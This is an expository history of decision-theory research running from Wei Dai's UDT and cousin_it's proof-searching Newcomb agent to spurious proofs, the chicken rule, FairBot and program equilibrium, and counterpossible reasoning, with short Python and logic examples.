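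Yudkowsky congratulated Wei Dai on reaching what he called the key insight behind timeless decision theory. Wei Dai asked why Yudkowsky hadn't explained it earlier, and Yudkowsky followed up with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. Yudkowsky also said that his theory didn't handle counterfactual mugging and that Wei Dai might have solved it. Wei Dai credited Nesov with the idea of not updating.

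### An oracle or a simulator

The April post is named in the comments on Wei Dai's post. A commenter proposed a more rigorous version of Newcomb-like problems, in which the player's program picks a row of a payoff matrix and a world program picks the column. The player's program can read the world program, which can't see the player's code but consults an opaque "oracle" about it.

Wei Dai asked what would go wrong if an ordinary simulator replaced the oracle, since S would see that the world program calls it twice, once in the simulator and once for real, and would work out that one-boxing gives the best result. The commenter gave two reasons for the oracle. It keeps naive programs from simulating the world and recursing forever, and it marks where predictions occur in the world program, which no program can determine in general because of Rice's theorem. Cousin_it had raised both obstacles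 in the April argument.

Wei Dai objected that an AI can't avoid judging what other programs do, so it has to use methods that sometimes give wrong answers. He also asked how an AI that met Omega in real life would know to model the situation with an oracle.

The commenter then cited "Formalizing Newcomb's" and said that Yudkowsky, in the comments on that post, had in effect preferred the oracle to the simulator. Yudkowsky answered "Wha?" and explained that when he chose case 3, the terminating Omega, he meant a predictor that reasons about a program without fully simulating it. The commenter conceded that he might have misread Yudkowsky.

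This is the clearest documented connection between the April post and UDT, and it is slight. It concerns a remark Yudkowsky made under the post, not the post's own argument. Wei Dai's theory was already on the page above it.

### An agent that looks for proofs

cousin_it replaced the unspecified intuition with proof search, first for the Prisoner's Dilemma. In his post *AI cooperation in practice* (2010), a program cooperates if it can prove that both players return the same answer. Suppose that two such programs meet and that a proof of this exists. Each of them finds it, both cooperate, and so they do return the same answer. Löb's theorem turns the circle into a real proof: a formal system that proves "if P is provable, then P" also proves P. Given enough room to search, then, both programs find the proof and cooperate, and they don't need identical text.

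The general version followed on 12 August 2010, in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. Here `world()` is a function that calls `agent()` and returns the resulting utility, and `agent()` has access to the source code of both. For Newcomb's problem, with 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing, the world in regular Python is:

```
def world():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
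    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

The agent goes through all proofs up to a fixed maximum length and collects theorems of the form "`agent() == A` implies `world() == U`". When the search ends, it picks the theorem with the highest U and returns the corresponding A.

Two such theorems are easy to prove from the code:

| Assume | Value of `box2` | Added from `box1` | So `world()` returns |
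| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `agent() == 1` | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| `agent() == 2` | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The agent returns 1 and the world returns $1,000,000. Neither proof uses the source code of `agent()`. The dominance argument's $1,001,000 doesn't appear, because it would require one call to `agent()` to return 1 and the other to return 2.

One reader worried that two such agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma would call each other forever. cousin_it replied that the agent only enumerates proofs and never calls itself, and that the limit on proof length guarantees it stops. He suggested that an agent that finds no proof could act at random or return zero. He also admitted that the design was completely impractical.

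### Why the false premise does no harm

The agent returns 1, so `agent() == 2` is false. In logic, an implication with a false premise is true whatever its conclusion. The statement "`agent() == 2` implies `world() == 5000000`" is therefore true, and if the agent proved it, it would take both boxes and get $1,000.

Suppose the search did find a proof that two-boxing yields 5,000,000. Five million is more than one million, so the agent returns 2. Tracing the run step by step then proves `agent() == 2`. Together with the two theorems about two-boxing, this proves that `world()` returns both 1,000 and 5,000,000, so the proof system is inconsistent. If the search also found a proof of a still higher figure for one-boxing, the agent would return 1 and the same kind of contradiction would follow. So if the system is consistent, the search never finds the bad proof.

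The agent can't use this argument to predict its own choice. To prove that it will return 1, it would have to prove that its search won't later find a proof that returning 2 gives a higher payoff, which requires proving that its proof system is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency.

If there were a short proof of `agent() == 1`, the agent would return 2, contradicting the proof. It could quickly derive from the proof that `agent() == 2` is false, and then that `agent() == 2` implies a payoff of a billion dollars. The agent responds to any short proof of its own choice as `contrary` responds to a prediction, although nobody wrote that behavior into its code. The full trace of the run does prove what the agent returns, but that proof is longer than the search, so the search never finds it.

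The safeguard depends on provability, and truth alone wouldn't be enough. A commenter showed this with a world that pays 1000 if the agent returns 1 and 5 if it returns 2. Let an "evil" intuition module assign 99 percent probability to two statements: returning 1 implies a payoff of 1, and returning 2 implies a payoff of 5. The agent returns 2 and gets 5. Both statements turn out to be true, the first because its premise is false, and the agent has lost 995. An intuition module of the kind that Wei Dai left open could therefore never say anything false and still ruin the agent that relies on it. (Some later versions of the proof-searching agent are open to a similar failure, through what people came to call spurious proofs.)

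### Controlling a constant program

`world()` takes no parameters, so its code alone determines its output. In *Controlling Constant Programs* (5 September 2010), Nesov considered what it can mean for an agent to control a program whose output is already settled.

He answers that the result may be settled even if the agent can't work it out. Statements such as `agent() == 1` are special because the agent can make them true by returning 1. Doing so also settles what the world returns, through the implications the agent has proved. Nesov calls this ambient control because the agent acts through every place where its decision has logical consequences.

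The places needn't be visible in the code. In Nesov's variant `world2()`, the line that fills the box calls `agent2()`, a predictor whose code looks nothing like the agent's but which is known to give the same output. Some readers had asked why the agent didn't replace the calls to `agent()` with each constant in turn, run the world and pick the best result. That works in `world()`, but in `world2()` it changes the player's act without changing the prediction, so two-boxing looks $1,000 better whatever `agent2()` returns. This is the dominance argument again, and an agent that follows it gets $1,000. An agent that can prove that `agent2()` and `agent()` return the same value recovers the two theorems of the original model and takes one box.

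### What the model settles by definition

In `world()`, the predictor is a second call to the agent. This specifies the prediction method, as cousin_it had wanted in April, and makes the prediction always correct, because a deterministic program gives the same output every time.

This removes several of the April difficulties. The agent doesn't need a credence in being the simulated copy, since it computes one answer that serves for both calls. A contrarian could consult this predictor only by calling itself, and would then never return anything. Ord's two ways of imagining a different choice, before Omega looks or after, reduce to one, because changing what `agent()` returns changes both calls. That last result depends on how cousin_it wrote the program, though, and a two-boxer who thinks the prediction should stay fixed can object to the program.

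The model's stated limit is that the agent can do well only if `world()` depends on nothing but what `agent()` returns. A world that reads the agent's source code or counts its computing steps could single out this agent and punish it, and no agent does well in every world of that kind. In April cousin_it had complained about an Omega that penalizes people for how they think. By 2010 he had a "semi-worked-out" notion of a "fair" class of problems, in which only the action counts. The class includes Newcomb's problem but not the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between programs, because a player there has to look at how the opponent reasons. He thought even a slight asymmetry in the payoffs of that game put the proof-searching agents "back to square one".

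### Who gets the credit

cousin_it opened the August 2010 post by acknowledging his debts. He claimed priority only for "the specific formalization offered here", and traced its ancestry back through Nesov's ambient control and Wei Dai's UDT to Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. He doesn't mention "Formalizing Newcomb's". Nesov's account of prior work in *Controlling Constant Programs* doesn't either. It credits Yudkowsky, Wei Dai and cousin_it, the last for the proof-searching program in the Prisoner's Dilemma and for the general model that he drew from it.

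The April post has the same author as the 2010 model and shares some of its concerns, but neither man names the post as a source. cousin_it's account of how he came to this work starts three weeks after the post. He later told another member that the community's encouragement had kept him going, and that he probably wouldn't have continued if "Re-formalizing PD" had been received coldly.

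## Repairing the proof-based agent, 2011 to 2026

The agent that cousin_it published in August 2010 searches only proofs up to a fixed length, and nothing in `world()` determines that length. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (December 2011), cousin_it called this limit a "magic constant". If the limit is too small, the search never reaches the proofs about the boxes. Without a limit, the agent has to act on the first proofs it finds, and a valid proof can then lead it to lose the million.

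### A proof that makes itself true

Suppose the agent stops as soon as it finds a proof that gives a payoff for each act. Let X be the statement "two-boxing yields $1,000 and one-boxing yields $0", and suppose the agent finds a proof of X first. Since $1,000 is more than $0, the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000, which makes the first half of X true. The second half is also true, because it only says what happens if the agent one-boxes, and the agent doesn't. So the proof was valid, but by acting on it the agent got $999,000 less than it would have by one-boxing. LessWrong members call this a spurious proof.

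For some agents, such a proof must exist. One example is an agent that searches specifically for a proof of X. If X is provable, the search finds the proof, the agent two-boxes, and X is true. The proof system can verify this from the agent's code, so it proves "if X is provable, then X". By Löb's theorem it then proves X, and the agent two-boxes.

This is adapted from cousin_it's argument in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (March 2012), which uses a simpler world where act 1 pays 5 and act 2 pays 10. The agent receives a proof from a separate search function, checks that it is valid, and takes the act it supports. The function searches for a proof that act 1 pays 5 and that anything else pays at most 5. By Löb's theorem it finds one, and the agent gets 5. cousin_it credited Benja Fallenstein with first seeing that spurious proofs were a problem.

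This can happen even if nobody rigs the search. Suppose the world does a long calculation before it pays the 10. A genuine proof that act 2 is better has to follow the calculation to the end, but the spurious proof can skip it because it depends only on the agent not taking act 2. A search that begins with the acts likely to have short proofs may therefore reach the spurious proof first. If the calculation ends in 0 instead of 10, a spurious proof may even lead the agent to the right choice.

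### Playing chicken with the universe

The December 2011 model, which cousin_it credits to Nesov and himself, removes the limit by giving the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program halts. A program that searches for a proof of a statement until it finds one halts only if a proof exists, so the agent can use the oracle to find out whether a formal system S proves the statement. S might be Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers.

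The agent then follows three steps:

1. If S proves that the agent won't take some act, take that act at once.
2. For each act, find a payoff such that S proves that taking the act yields it. If some act has none, "break down and cry".
3. Take the act with the highest payoff.

Step 1 is the chicken rule. Nesov wrote in the comments that he had worked it out that April, in the form "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity".

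Two lemmas show that this agent one-boxes. The first is that S proves, as in the 2010 model, that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000. The second is that S proves no other figures. Suppose S also proved that one-boxing yields $0. Since one-boxing can't yield both $0 and $1,000,000, S would then prove that the agent doesn't one-box. But step 1 would then make the agent one-box, so S would have proved something false. This can't happen if S is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. The agent therefore compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes one box.

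The agent still returns a definite answer and still won't two-box, but S can't prove that it won't. As a result, the model has a clear standard of optimality: whenever S proves that an act is best, the agent takes it.

The standard applies only where S proves a payoff for every act, and cousin_it said in the comments that he had no good account of even slightly asymmetric games. Readers proposed a more direct test, which would reject a conditional if its shortest proof works by refuting its premise. cousin_it answered that someone could tweak the formal system to make some proofs longer than others, so a proof of good behavior would depend on the order in which the search lists proofs.

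### Newcomb's problem in provability logic

Like a perfect predictor, the oracle is not available. *From halting oracles to modal logic* (February 2015) explains how to remove it by rewriting both programs as formulas of provability logic, in which □P means "PA proves P".

Suppose a world pays 10 if the agent takes a certain act and 5 otherwise, and the agent takes the act exactly when PA proves that it leads to 10. If a stands for "the agent takes the act" and u for "the payoff is 10", then the world is u ↔ a and the agent is a ↔ □(a → u). Substituting a for u in the agent's formula gives a ↔ □(a → a). PA proves a → a, so the agent takes the act and gets 10.

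Slepnev's slides, *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, do the same for Newcomb's problem. Let A mean that the agent one-boxes. The prediction is true exactly when A is, the agent gets the $1,000 exactly when A is false, and it gets the million exactly when the prediction is true. The agent goes through the outcomes from best to worst, trying one-boxing before two-boxing, and acts on the first conditional that PA proves.

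| Conditional | What PA would have to prove | Does it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-boxing yields both prizes | The agent doesn't one-box | No |
| Two-boxing yields both prizes | The agent one-boxes | No |
| One-boxing yields only the million | Nothing beyond the equations | Yes |

If PA proved the conditional in the top row, the agent would immediately one-box, and PA would have proved a falsehood. Likewise, a proof of the conditional in the next row would make the agent two-box just after PA had proved that it one-boxes. The order of the search therefore has the same effect as the chicken rule, without a separate step.

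In the agent's formula, every mention of its own act is inside a box. This guarantees that the equations have a solution, and an ordinary program can find the solution and check whether it is true. However, the language is narrower, since most programs don't translate into such formulas.

### When the agent can run the predictor

An agent can also lose the million without any spurious proof. Gary Drescher, an AI researcher, devised a problem called "Agent simulates predictor", which cousin_it posted on LessWrong in May 2011. Omega has too little computing power to run the agent, but it can still reason about the agent's code. The agent has enough power to run Omega. It does so, learns what Omega predicted, treats the prediction as settled, and takes both boxes. Omega can work this out in advance, so it leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

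This is the same setup as the copied scanner of April 2009, except that Omega is right. That is because the agent takes both boxes whatever the prediction, as `greedy` does, instead of defying it, as `contrarian` does.

*agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* (2015) gives a formal version with two proof systems, PA and the much stronger set theory ZFC, which proves that PA is sound. In the case where the agent succeeds, Omega searches all proofs in PA, and the agent searches proofs in ZFC up to a length limit. The agent's run is finite, so PA can prove what the agent does. ZFC therefore proves that the agent one-boxes exactly when PA proves that it does. From this, ZFC proves that one-boxing yields the million, so the agent one-boxes.

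When the systems are swapped, the agent uses PA and Omega uses ZFC. Omega's search is finite, so the agent can trace it and prove what is in the box. If the box is full, the agent proves that two-boxing pays $1,001,000. If it is empty, the agent proves that two-boxing pays $1,000. The agent takes both boxes either way. ZFC has a short proof of this, so Omega leaves the box empty.

A commenter thought two-boxing might be correct here, because PA can't prove that Omega's proof system is consistent. The commenter still worried that the agent proves "one-boxing yields $0" without proving "one-boxing yields $1,000,000".

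The discussion in *is agent simulates predictor a fair problem* (2019) starts from the paper on functional decision theory by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. Like cousin_it in 2010, they count a problem as fair if only the agent's decisions matter. A predictor that can analyze only simple enough agents seems to break that rule. In one reply, someone who had defined three equivalent classes of fair problems agreed that this one fits none of them. Another reply described a long series of such games in which the predictor learns from the agent's earlier choices. The game then looks fair, because only the agent's policy matters in the end, whatever its source code.

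A third participant didn't see why anyone should want a definition that excludes the problem, and connected the problem with bargaining. In the game quoted in the thread, a human and an agent that can simulate the human each write down an integer from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each is paid their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The human writes 9, trusting the agent to foresee it, and the agent's best choice is then to write 1. The person who had asked the question replied that this is just what happens when agents deal with each other.

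In the formal version, the payout depends on more than the act, so the problem is unfair by the strict definition. A one-boxer whose choice Omega can't prove gets an empty box, while the program `return 1` gets a million dollars. The unfairness doesn't excuse the losing agent, because Omega analyzed it correctly and would have paid it for provably one-boxing.

### Programs that prove things and programs that simulate

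In a Prisoner's Dilemma between programs, both players are predictors. Game theorists call a set of programs a program equilibrium if no author could gain by submitting a different program. Two programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves form such an equilibrium, but this approach is as brittle as cousin_it's prefix test, so researchers later looked for less brittle programs.

The best-known proof-based program is FairBot, which Barasz and colleagues published in 2014. It cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, traces it to unpublished work by Slepnev (cousin_it). Two FairBots cooperate with each other by Löb's theorem, as cousin_it's 2010 programs did.

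On AXRP, Oesterheld pointed out that the argument works the same way regardless of which act is the good one. If FairBot is changed to defect when it can prove that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperate, two copies will defect against each other. As with the spurious proof of X, the program brings about whatever it first tries to prove.

No real program can decide what PA proves, but Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that FairBots with a limit on proof length also cooperate. The limits must be large enough but needn't be equal, so the constant that bothered cousin_it matters much less here.

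FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which it could safely exploit because CooperateBot cooperates with everybody. PrudentBot, from the same 2014 paper, therefore cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. PA is too weak for this second proof when the opponent is FairBot. Proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot requires showing that PA doesn't prove that DefectBot cooperates, which requires assuming that PA is consistent. PrudentBot therefore searches for the second proof in PA plus that assumption.

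An agent can simulate its opponent instead of proving things about it. Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot, from a 2019 paper, cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise copies its simulated opponent, just as MimicBot does. With the payoffs in Oesterheld's note, cooperating is the best reply to this bot if ε is at most 2/3.

In "Re-formalizing PD", cousin_it had also proposed using random numbers to stop programs from simulating each other forever. Oesterheld's program closely resembles this proposal, but his note cites his own 2019 paper for the program and doesn't mention the LessWrong post, so any influence is undocumented.

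The note's main result is that agents of the two kinds can cooperate with each other. If FairBot cooperates, the grounded FairBot certainly does too, whether it copies FairBot or cooperates by chance. So if PA proves that the grounded FairBot cooperates, FairBot cooperates, and then so does the grounded FairBot. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore does prove that the grounded FairBot cooperates, and both cooperate. PrudentBot has to be adjusted, because a grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates even with DefectBot. The adjusted version requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot with at least some probability θ. If θ is no higher than 1 − ε, PrudentBot and the grounded FairBot cooperate. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects.

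The grounded FairBot can safely run only about one simulation, because running more can create the endless tree that cousin_it warned about in 2009. The problem is acute with three players, since each would like to check both of the others. In February 2026, Oesterheld explained on AXRP how he, Emery Cooper and Vincent Conitzer had solved it. All the programs receive the same random sequence of numbers between 0 and 1. A program stops and acts if the next number is below ε. Otherwise it deletes that number and passes the rest of the sequence to every simulation it starts, so all the branches stop at the same number.

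The program can now look back over several rounds of an imaginary repeated game, including its own past moves. With shared randomness, such programs can sustain any outcome that gives every player more than they would get if all the others punished them. (Oesterheld has mixed feelings about this, because it includes a lot of bad outcomes.)

If each program has only a private sequence, the imaginary histories no longer match. Suppose two players want to punish a third, Alice, for defecting. One may simulate a history in which Alice defects while the other simulates one in which she doesn't, so only one punishes her. If the punishment requires both players, Alice can get away with occasional defections. At the time of the interview, nobody had published a proof that programs like FairBot could reach the full range of outcomes with shared randomness, though Oesterheld was fairly sure they could.

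Exploiting CooperateBot turned out to be harder than it looks. Oesterheld said that a program would ideally check whether its opponent would still cooperate if the program defected. But if the program in fact cooperates, the premise that it defects is false, and spurious proofs become a problem again. PrudentBot avoids this by checking how the opponent plays against DefectBot, which is a different program.

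### What "if I did otherwise" could mean

In 2015, Soares and Fallenstein addressed the question directly in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. A counterpossible is a conditional whose premise is logically impossible, such as "if this program returned 2" when the program returns 1.

In one attempt, Soares and Fallenstein modify the causal graph of a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of an agent. An ordinary graph has a separate node for each player's act, so changing one act doesn't affect the other, and defection looks better. They add a node for the algorithm that both copies run. Setting it to "cooperate" changes both acts, so cooperation looks better. But drawing the graph requires recognizing the same algorithm in another programming language, or an opponent that mirrors the agent only 80 percent of the time. There is also no general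 rule for how changing the output of one algorithm should affect others that are merely correlated with it.

The other attempt is to search for proofs about each outcome, from the best down. This needs no graph, because a proof about the world covers every place where the agent occurs. The search works when an agent evaluates its own choice, for the reason given in the table above, but it can fail badly when the agent evaluates another program's choice. Suppose that High pays 3, Med pays 2 and Low pays 1, and that the other program always outputs Low. PA proves that the program doesn't output Med, so it also proves that if the program outputs Med, the payoff is 3. A search that tries Med before High will therefore recommend Med.

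Soares and Fallenstein also see no clear way to extend the method to uncertain worlds. An agent that maximizes expected utility would have to condition on an act it provably doesn't take, which has probability zero.

The philosopher Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, makes this gap one of his main objections to Yudkowsky and Soares, whose paper he had refereed for a journal. In functional decision theory, an agent evaluates an act by supposing that the theory recommends it. If the theory actually recommends something else, that supposition is mathematically false, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to work out what would follow from it, though they list this as an open problem.

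When mathematicians suppose something false to refute it, they accept whatever follows. By that standard, Schwarz writes, if the theory recommended two-boxing, the second box would be empty, and it would also contain a million and a round square. He adds that an agent that supposes the falsehood while staying certain of basic arithmetic has incoherent probabilities. It is also unclear what else to hold fixed, such as the theory's answers to other problems. Schwarz would take both boxes, but these objections don't depend on that. He suggests supposing instead "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem", which is possible.

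The difference between mathematical truth and provability helps in the halting-oracle model, though Schwarz says in passing that it won't. It is true in that model that the agent won't two-box, but S can't prove it, so S doesn't prove that two-boxing yields a round square.

An example from *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* shows that this protection has limits. Act 2 yields 5. Act 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes act 1 only if PA proves that act 1 yields 10.

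Suppose the agent takes act 1. Then PA has proved that act 1 pays 10, and by tracing the agent's code it also proves that the agent takes act 1. So PA proves that the payoff is 10, and therefore that PA is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so PA is inconsistent and act 1 pays 0. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves "if the agent takes act 1, it gets 0". The agent takes act 2 and gets 5.

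PA is consistent, so act 1 was worth 10. PA also can't prove that the agent avoids act 1, so the proof of the misleading conditional doesn't work by refuting its premise.

A programmer who chose the agent's code from outside would submit `return 1` and collect the 10. Program equilibrium always uses this outside view. Oesterheld said on AXRP that this makes the question less philosophical, but he didn't think program equilibrium had settled how a program that others are simulating should reason about its own choice.
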